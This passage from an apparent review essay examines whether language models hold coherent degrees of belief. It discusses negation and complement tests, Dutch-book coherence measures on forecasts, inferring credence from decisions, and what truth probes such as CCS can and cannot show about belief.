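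Qwen's probabilities were measured in two ways. The first was the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The second was the number Qwen gave when prompted for a probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
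| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "no" favoured for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B err in opposite directions. By the first-token readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", its average credence was 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it didn't. A researcher who saw only these results might doubt that the model had any attitude to the negations. But when the model stated its probabilities as numbers, most pairs summed to nearly 1, and it accepted both statements more often than it rejected both. How incoherent the model appears therefore depends partly on the readout.

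The stated numbers also look more coherent than they would if the model used the whole scale. Two values, 0.95 and 0.05, make up 70% of them. When the model gives one of these to a statement and the other to its negation, they sum to 1 and satisfy the complement rule exactly. When it gives 0.95 to both, the sum is 1.9. This explains how the stated numbers can have a larger average error than Jev's probabilities even though a smaller share of their sums are off by more than 0.1. The model often seems to choose yes or no and then attach a stock number to that answer, which would be closer to full belief than to credence.

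### Noise, confidence and the word "not"

Even a coherent model would miss 1 slightly if its answers varied between runs. To find out how much, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. Let s₁ and n₁ be its probabilities for a statement and its negation the first time, and s₂ and n₂ the second time. The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s₁ + n₁) − (s₂ + n₂)| / √2

The division by √2 is needed because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one sum. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average violation, so random variation accounts for little of its incoherence. For Qwen's first-token readout, the noise floor was 0.006, estimated from 20 cases.

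Differences in confidence could also distort the comparison, because a system that gives only probabilities near 0 and 1 has less room for small errors and can look more coherent than a cautious one. Li and colleagues therefore compared the two systems on the 253 pairs where both gave "The label is X" nearly the same probability. The average violation on these pairs was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-token readout.

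They also removed the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives. Jev's violation fell slightly, to 0.057, but Qwen's rose to 0.385. Qwen was therefore doing worse on the straightforward negations than on the double negatives.

The word "not" isn't the main cause either. Li and colleagues also asked about the complement without it, in the form "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?". Exactly one of three labels applies in each case, so a coherent system's credences must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for their complements, whatever the right answers are:

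| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| The label is not X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Qwen's first-token credences are too low for all three forms, and furthest below the target for the form with "either". The model gives complements too little probability however the researchers word them. If they had asked only about X and not-X, they might have mistaken this for trouble with negation.

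Jev's main error is giving single labels too much probability. The excess is small in a negation pair but adds up over three labels, whose probabilities sum to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. Tversky and Koehler found the same pattern in people. Jev's violations are also larger at intermediate credences, averaging 0.142 when its credence in X is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token violations stay large even when its credence is close to 0 or 1.

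Li and colleagues did not test whether rewording a question without changing its meaning has a similar effect. This matters most for Jev, whose answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z" differ by 0.060 on average. That is almost as much as its violation of the complement rule, so some of that violation may come from sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen with reasoning mode switched off, which may have made it less coherent than in normal use. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so nobody outside the company can say why Jev does better.

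### The largest guaranteed profit

A set of credences can be incoherent even if it passes every check on pairs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore test whole sets of forecasts. They treat each probability a model states as the price of a bet, as in the sure-loss argument, and calculate the most someone could be sure of winning by betting against the model.

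Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in cell j, meaning one of the finest possibilities that the events distinguish, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If cell j turns out to be the actual one, the profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The bettor chooses stakes to maximize this profit in the worst cell, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to no more than $1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. If that maximum is 0, the forecasts are coherent.

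If the credences are 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p, the bettor's best strategy is to bet 50 cents against each. If p is true, she loses 5 cents on the first bet and wins 15 on the second. If p is false, she wins 45 cents on the first and loses 35 on the second. Either way she makes 10 cents, so the measure is 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar show that the same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. It is the smallest limit on how far each forecast can move that still allows them to be made coherent. Here both credences have to fall by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.2.

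They used stock returns as their events. Each prompt gave a model 60 days of a stock's returns, usually without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which generate sixteen propositions, just as p and q do. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models had to give probabilities for 14 of these propositions, all except the contradiction and the tautology. Each question went to a separate session, so a model could not see its other answers.

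In one especially incoherent set of probabilities, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These sum to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. At those odds, someone could buy a bet on each of the two smaller ranges that pays a third of a dollar if it wins, sell a bet on the full range with the same payout, and be sure to make about 1.1 cents.

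GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. Much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also tested, so newer models do not always make more coherent forecasts. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But coherence differed by a factor of about 100 across the models, while average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

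### Richer relations and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar then studied what made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. They gave it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then added questions about combinations, such as both stocks falling sharply. Adding these questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the entire guaranteed profit in the simpler test.

Adding questions can never lower this measure, because it gives the bettor more options. To separate the effect of the number of questions from that of the logical relations among them, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events. Each set had four events about one stock and four that combined one of those events with an event about the other stock. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations covered every way one of the single events could happen, without overlap, so their probabilities had to sum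 to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination involved a different single event. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days. So the model's answers were less coherent when they had to satisfy more relations, even with the same number of questions.

Irrelevant details reduced coherence more. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user, saying for example that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note that expressed optimism and one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A likely reason is that the note accompanied every question. If it moves the answers about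 an event and about its complement towards 0.7, they will sum to more than 1.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Instructing it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company. The answers were identical in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the cause of the incoherence.

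### One conversation or several

The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one prompt. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but asking together about two events with a weaker logical relation increased it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast in other models. They started from forecasting questions about public events, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and tested three rules:

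- Normalisation: the probabilities of possibilities that exclude each other and cover every case must sum to 1, as those of an event and its complement must.
- Monotonicity: if one event includes another, it must be at least as probable. A score of 90% or higher is at least as likely as one of 95% or higher.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

Filbry and colleagues tested each rule in ten scenarios. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30. These rates measure how often a Dutch book was possible, so a tiny mismatch counts as much as a large one.

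A conversation also helps to explain an impressive result for GPT-5. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it 78 questions about which candidate would win various states in the 2020 American presidential election. They did this 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, education and home state, to match the participants in an earlier experiment. The sum of the probabilities it gave for Donald Trump winning a state and Joe Biden winning that state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. None of the questions used the word "not", and Imannezhad and colleagues note that people generally do better when a negation is explicit.

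The design made this test easy for GPT-5. It could always see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. If it had already given Biden's chances in Ohio, for example, it could subtract that number from 100 to get Trump's. Later questions asked about combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, and GPT-5 could soon no longer see its answers about single states. In 18.8% of its judgments about conjunctions, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts. People did so in 58.5% of theirs. The difference between GPT-5's results on complements and conjunctions is consistent with much of its coherence coming from seeing its earlier answers, though conjunctions are also harder.

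Jev is an exception. Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about a case in one request, and its average violation was still 0.064. Jev may process each question separately even when they arrive together.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation that keeps separate conversations consistent. This fits the idea that each conversation is a separate believer, but a model could also have one stable representation and convert it into numbers differently each time. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were close to coherent even across separate sessions. But every session contained the same 60 returns, so the model could have worked out similar frequencies each time without having a settled opinion about the stock.

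Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly when they receive evidence. According to Bayes' rule, the new credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In one task, models received the starting probabilities of eight invented protein classes and the results of up to six experiments. When models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities were soon far from correct. With reasoning they were nearly exact, and when the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close by writing and running code. This shows mainly that models can do the arithmetic on numbers they are given. A version of Twenty Questions reveals more about their own attitudes, because Filbry and colleagues calculated the correct answer from the probabilities the model itself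 had assigned to each reply. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* that extended reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to give coherent answers by rewarding a model more when a bettor could guarantee less profit from its answers to a set of related questions. Developers could calculate this reward exactly without knowing what actually happened, so they could use it for events years ahead. Andrews and Sarkar have not tried it.

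If this were the only reward, a model could easily earn it without learning anything useful. A model that gave 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every complement would pass all of Li and colleagues' tests. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Developers would have to reward accuracy as well.

Rewarding accuracy should favour coherence, by Joyce's argument, but the incentive is weak for small violations. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 0.064 more or less than 1, the avoidable squared error is only 0.002. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, but Jev is still incoherent. Li and colleagues cite work by Krish Matta, Atharv Naphade and Andy Zou in which improving a model's calibration could leave violations of the probability axioms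 unchanged.

If developers trained a model on the complement rule, its success on that rule would be weaker evidence about its attitudes, for the same reason that a probe trained on the rule can't be used to test it. Researchers could instead test relations that weren't used in training, or check whether the model's decisions had also become more consistent.

### One degree of belief behind many answers

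In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder added evidence from models' decisions. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in medicine, the game Werewolf and social science. Three prompts asked how likely an event was, and the model had to state a number, choose from a scale between "very unlikely" and "very likely", or pick one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease.

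Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For each decision prompt j, the probability that the model chooses to act is

σ(αⱼ + βⱼ · ln(z / (1 − z)))

where σ is the logistic function that probes also use. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and are the same for every case. βⱼ has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act, and a larger βⱼ makes the switch from not acting to acting more abrupt.

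Suppose that for one bet α is 1.39 and β is 2. A model whose degree of belief z is 0.5 will then accept the bet about 80% of the time, and one whose z is 0.2 will accept it about 20% of the time. A model is equally likely to accept or decline when z is 1/3. If the bet wins two points or loses one, this is also where a model maximizing its expected score would switch from declining to accepting.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the prompts' numbers from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's probability reports alone and predicted its decisions, then did the reverse. The quality of the predictions depended heavily on how capable the model was:

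| | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking pairs of responses correctly | About 80 to 95% | Much lower |
| Variation in the responses explained | About 60 to 90% | Much lower |
| Predicting an unfamiliar kind of prompt or subject | Still highly accurate | Clearly less accurate than for familiar ones |
| Switching point for decisions | Close to the one the prompt implied | Often different for equivalent prompts |

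Smolin and Wilder's most impressive result is that they could predict a model's responses to unfamiliar prompts. They could predict its bets from estimates of how it responds to thresholds and penalties, and its decisions in one subject from data on the other two. This would be hard if the model reacted to each type of prompt in an unrelated way.

They also allowed each case to have two hidden numbers instead of one. The second number should have improved the predictions if one attitude guided a model's bets and another guided its reports, but it made no detectable difference.

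### Predictable behaviour, incoherent numbers

A model's responses can be highly predictable from one degree of belief even if its stated numbers break the axioms. Suppose a model leans slightly towards "yes", so that it adds 0.1 to its degree of belief in whatever a question asks about:

| Degree of belief in p | Stated for p | Stated for not-p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
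| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Every pair violates the complement rule by 0.2. But anyone who knows about the lean can work out the degree of belief from either number and predict the other number exactly. The lean would not lower a model's score under Smolin and Wilder's method, because each decision prompt can have its own switching point and a correct ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch but don't test whether it is predictable.

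A constant lean explains part of Jev's errors. Its sums are too high by 0.054 on average, and their average distance from 1 is only a little larger, at 0.064, so most of them are too high. Qwen's stated probabilities also sum to 1.054 on average, but the average distance from 1 is 0.122, so its errors vary much more from case to case, which a constant lean can't explain.

An interpretationist treats the probabilities a model states as behaviour that its beliefs have to explain, like its bets and decisions, and not necessarily as its credences. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both p and not-p. If a credence of 0.5 and a slight lean towards "yes" together explain these answers, she can attribute that credence and treat the excess as a quirk of reporting. Smolin and Wilder's results give her good reason to do this for capable models, but less reason for weak models, whose responses to equivalent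 prompts are harder to reconcile.

A sceptic could object that a simple formula for the risk of kidney disease, with a rule for when to screen, would fit the same equations perfectly, and nobody thinks a formula has beliefs. Interpretationists can reply that they also require sufficiently complex behaviour, and that no such formula can play Werewolf or respond to a bet described in words. This reply is fair, but it relies on the models' other abilities as well as on how well one number predicts their choices.

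Smolin and Wilder asked for only one numerical probability per case, always for the same event and never for its complement. Their method therefore implies a credence of 1 − z in the negation without checking that the model has one. They could check by adding negated versions of the prompts. If the z inferred from the original prompts also predicted the answers to the negated ones, with a higher z making "yes" less likely, a single attitude would explain both sets of answers, even if the stated numbers didn't sum to 1. If predicting the answers to the negated prompts required a separate hidden number, it would be much harder to say that the model had one degree of belief about whether the patient was ill.

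## What would passing or failing the test show about belief?

Suppose a researcher runs a probe on a thousand claims and their negations, and every pair of readings sums to within 0.02 of 1, although she did not train the probe to produce this result. Something in the model's hidden states therefore reverses when she adds "not". It may not be the model's credences, because things other than belief also reverse in this way.

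### Other things that respect negation

Truth in some other possible world is the clearest case. In a world where Paris is in Spain, every sentence is still either true or false, and its negation has the opposite value. A readout that gave 1 to the sentences true in that world and 0 to the rest would satisfy the complement rule, the partition check and every other consequence of the probability axioms, even though it would give 1 to "Paris is in Spain", which is false in the actual world.

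A readout can pass a negation test by tracking popular opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the property of being believed by most Westerners. Suppose a readout returns the share of Westerners who believe a claim, and that all of them have consistent opinions on everything. If 70% believe p, then 30% believe not-p, so the shares sum to 1. The shares also pass tests with conjunctions, because an average of coherent opinions is coherent. A readout that returned only the majority view, as 1 or 0, would fail the conjunction tests. If one person believes both p and q, a second believes only p and a third believes only q, then a majority believes p and a majority believes q, but only one person in three believes "p and q". Testing more logical relations than negation therefore rules out some alternatives to belief, but not all.

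Levinstein and Herrmann give a general formula. For any sentence x and any property P that it might have,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

If P is the property of being commonly believed, the formula pairs "true and commonly believed" with "false or not commonly believed". The equation is correct, but the second half is not the first property applied to the negated sentence. For example, a true sentence that few people believe lacks the first property because it isn't commonly believed, and its negation lacks it because it is false. A readout for this property would return 0 for both sentences and fail the negation test. To pass, it would have to track the property in affirmative sentences and the opposite of the property in negated ones. A probe could do that if it also detected the word "not".

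### A perfect score for any feature

The same trick is behind a proof by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It concerns Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a probe whose outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question are confident and sum to 1. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as whether they contain an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Now imagine a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 as well. The averaged answer is

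½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

This probe sorts questions by counting letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes, using a version of the loss that treats high and low outputs symmetrically. If a probe disagrees with another sorting on some questions, we can subtract both of its outputs from 1 on those questions. The new probe has exactly the same loss and follows the other sorting.

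The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that any of them are linear or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In one, they trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy, which was high without these words, fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

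This is puzzling because both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same output and violate the consistency condition. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Farquhar and colleagues' online post about the work. According to the replies, the model's hidden states also encode a combination of the added word and the label, and this combination reverses between the two texts.

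Another experiment produced a result that is easier to mistake for a model's belief than "Banana". The prompt showed a character called Alice naming the topics of short texts. She answered correctly except when the topic was companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to remain under stricter tests of coherence. A model that predicts what many different people write needs to represent what those people think, and their opinions can be as coherent as the model's own.

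The argument is more convincing than the evidence for it. In a simpler version of the experiment, where the prompt stated Alice's opinion of a film, the probes might only have detected whether two words matched. Farquhar and colleagues also tried to get CCS to find the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They say they would be more optimistic if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from a character's.

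Training a probe on truth labels makes it less likely to track something other than truth, such as the word "Banana" or Alice's views on companies. But if the labels come from settled science, a researcher can't use them to tell whether the probe tracks what is true or what scientists accept.

### Does Tarski's theorem rule out truth probes?

An argument from logic seems to threaten every truth probe, however well someone trains it. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of expressive power can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, states what such a predicate T would have to do. For every sentence φ of the language,

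T("φ") ↔ φ

Under Tarski's condition, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But the condition leads to a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true.

Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe of a language model can exactly capture truth in a language rich enough to describe the probe. English can describe a probe and its outputs, so anyone can write the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." That sentence is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if it outputs FALSE, so the probe is wrong either way.

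Graded scores do not solve the problem. They help with the ordinary liar sentence, which a probe can consistently score at 0.5 (the solution to x = 1 − x). But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" is true if its score is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so the probe again gets it wrong whatever score it gives.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to sentences that depend on the probe's own output. It does not rule out a probe that is right about all ordinary claims, such as "Paris is in France" or claims about medicines or elections, because these do not mention a probe. Jansma trained a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B on 120 labelled sentences, and it classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. Its scores for the specially constructed sentences seemed to follow no pattern. Self-reference alone was not the cause, because the probe was right about "This sentence is written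 in English". Jansma accepts that probes can still be useful, and compares the situation to mathematics, which Tarski's theorem has not seriously held back.

People have the same blind spot. If Ana believes the sentence "Ana does not believe this sentence", she believes something false, and if she doesn't, she fails to believe something true. That is no reason to think she has no beliefs. A probe could even pass a negation test on Jansma's sentence by giving it 1 and its negation 0. Both readings would be wrong, but they would sum to 1.

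### What has to accompany a pass

Accuracy shows that the readings don't track what would be true in a world where Paris is in Spain, and success on new topics shows that they don't track a feature that happens to match the truth in one set of data. It is harder to rule out that they track the opinion of well-informed people. Researchers can use popular misconceptions to see whether the readings follow the facts or the common view, but they can't do this with mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

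Evidence that the model uses the state narrows the possibilities further. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural:

- *Information:* the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the model uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* the pattern could misrepresent the property.

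Something can carry information without having beliefs. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on Fred Dretske's definition, nothing can carry the information that p unless p is true. A state that only carried information in this sense could never be false, but beliefs often are.

Harding's information criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy, and both lists include use. Harding has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, which matter for truth but not for properties such as being plural. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for truth, because a model that can tag sentences as true can tag a false one as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't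 explain success or failure by themselves. The paper also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes it less general. This objection matters especially for belief. If Ana believes that her train leaves at six, the same belief explains when she packs, what she tells a friend and why she runs.

Even if misrepresentation is redundant as a criterion, it suggests a useful test. Training a probe on correct labels pushes it towards what is true, which differs from what the model takes to be true wherever the model is mistaken. Suppose a model sends everyone who wants to see Australia's parliament to Sydney. A readout of its beliefs should give a high value to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If a probe gives that sentence a low value, it may have found accurate information that the model doesn't act on. Steering can help to check this, because if changing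 a state has no effect on the model's advice, that state is probably not the belief behind it.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that a state could meet all these standards without being a belief. Its main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, but privately remain undecided. Acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some extent, so a researcher using a probe might find one and mistake it for a belief.

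Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Suppose a researcher gives a model identical descriptions of a mushroom, but one user wants to photograph it and the other wants to eat it. If the state that guides the model's advice assigns "This mushroom is edible" a value of 0.9 for the photographer and 0.4 for the diner, that state is acting like an acceptance. A difference in the advice alone would not show this, because a model with a credence of 0.9 in both cases should still warn the diner.

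Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with a model's behaviour across many conversations, varying the prompts, the earlier text, the available tools and the model's training. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Biologists first observe that birds fly and then ask what feathers contribute.

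Their criticism applies more to how researchers currently use probes than to probing itself. A researcher can probe the hidden states in both mushroom conversations, and Schouten and colleagues have already compared readings across contexts. But she also needs to know what advice the model gives, or she can't tell which state is guiding it. The best evidence would probably come from using a reading to predict what a model will do in an untested setting.

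### What could produce readings of 0.9 and 0.3?

Suppose the test fails because a probe gives 0.9 to "The Danube flows through Belgrade" and 0.3 to "The Danube does not flow through Belgrade", and the sum stays at 1.2 when the researcher repeats the measurement. At least six explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

**There is no attitude.** A probe returns numbers even for gibberish, so the two numbers in a negation test may not measure anything. In that case, readings should vary about as much between rewordings of one claim as between unrelated claims, and they should not predict the model's behaviour. The model might recommend a river cruise from Vienna to Belgrade to one user and tell the next that Belgrade has no river. The researcher should look for this pattern with several readouts, since one bad probe could produce it even if the model had an attitude to the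 claim.

**The probe may have found something that only correlates with truth.** It might partly be responding to the association between "Danube" and "Belgrade". The researcher can check this with false sentences about closely associated things, such as "The Danube flows through Prague", and with true sentences about unlikely pairs. If the readings follow association, the probe is at fault. The probe could also have found the right direction but put the decision boundary in the wrong place. The log-odds for 0.9 and 0.3 are about 2.20 and −0.85. Subtracting 0.675 from both gives readings of 0.82 and 0.18, which sum to 1. If the same correction works for most other pairs, including ones she did not use to calculate it, the model's attitudes may be coherent after all.

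**The model misread "not".** If the model had ignored the word, the second reading should have been close to 0.9, so a reading of 0.3 would suggest that "not" had only part of its proper effect. The model's output should also contain mistakes. For example, it might sometimes reword a negated sentence as an affirmative one. The readings should improve when the researcher expresses the same content without "not". If the model rewords negated sentences perfectly, the error is more likely to be in the probe.

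**The context changed the attitude.** A model may treat a sentence it reads as some evidence for what the sentence asserts. Suppose its credence that the Danube flows through Belgrade is normally 0.8. Reading the affirmative sentence raises that credence to 0.9, and reading the negated sentence raises its credence in the negation from 0.2 to 0.3. The model is coherent at each moment, but the researcher has combined readings from two different moments, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. To test this explanation, she could attribute both sentences to a source that is right only half the time, or present them as questions. The excess of 0.2 should then shrink.

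**The model suspends judgement.** A reading of 0.9 suggests confidence, so this interpretation fits the numbers badly. It could work if the model has a range of credences for each sentence and the probe returns the top of the range. A different readout should then find the lower ends, 0.7 and 0.1. The model should also act undecided. It might decline to bet on either side at odds that correspond to a probability of 0.8, or, if it had access to a map, check the route before booking a cruise. Jane Friedman's account of suspension would also require something in the model that amounts to settled indecision.

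**The attitude is real but incoherent.** If so, both readings should stay about the same when the researcher changes the wording or context, and both should predict behaviour. The model would accept bets on the claim as if its probability were 0.9, and bets on the negation as if its probability were 0.3, so a bookmaker could exploit it. Steering either state should change the corresponding bets. The researcher could also show the model both answers. If it recognises the conflict and revises one, it has the disposition to correct contradictions that Moss describes in people.

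These explanations can be true together. A model's credences might be slightly incoherent, and a badly placed decision boundary might make them look worse. A single pair will rarely show which explanations apply, but the pattern over many pairs can help. If nearly every sum is 1.2, there is probably one systematic cause, such as the position of the boundary or a tendency to believe what the text asserts. If the sums range from 0.6 to 1.5 with no pattern, it becomes more likely that the probe is not measuring an attitude.

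### What the outcomes mean on different accounts of belief

The accounts of belief disagree most when tests of a model's hidden states and tests of its behaviour give different results. If every probe fails but the model answers and bets consistently and acts on its answers, an interpretationist would attribute beliefs to it, and so would most dispositionalists. A representationalist would keep looking for the internal states responsible. If a probe passes but the model regularly contradicts itself, a representationalist could say that it has coherent beliefs and something interferes with their expression, while an interpretationist would attribute few beliefs to it. The table applies only if the researcher has ruled out faults in the probe, misreadings of "not" and effects of context.

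| Account | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalist | The probe may have found states that function as beliefs. They also have to carry the right content and cause the right behaviour. | The states may be conflicting beliefs, if they still guide behaviour and reasoning. If they do not, they are not beliefs, though others may exist elsewhere in the network. |
| Dispositionalist | The model fits one part of the pattern, if its answers pass and not just a probe. It should also draw the right conclusions and act on them in many settings. | Inconsistent answers make the model fit the pattern less well. It may be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that it believes the claim. A failure only in the hidden states matters little. |
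| Interpretationist | Consistent answers and choices make it possible to attribute beliefs. A probe's readings add support only if they help to explain behaviour. | Small or regular errors in answers may be quirks of reporting. Large, irregular contradictions leave no good reason to attribute a belief on the matter. |
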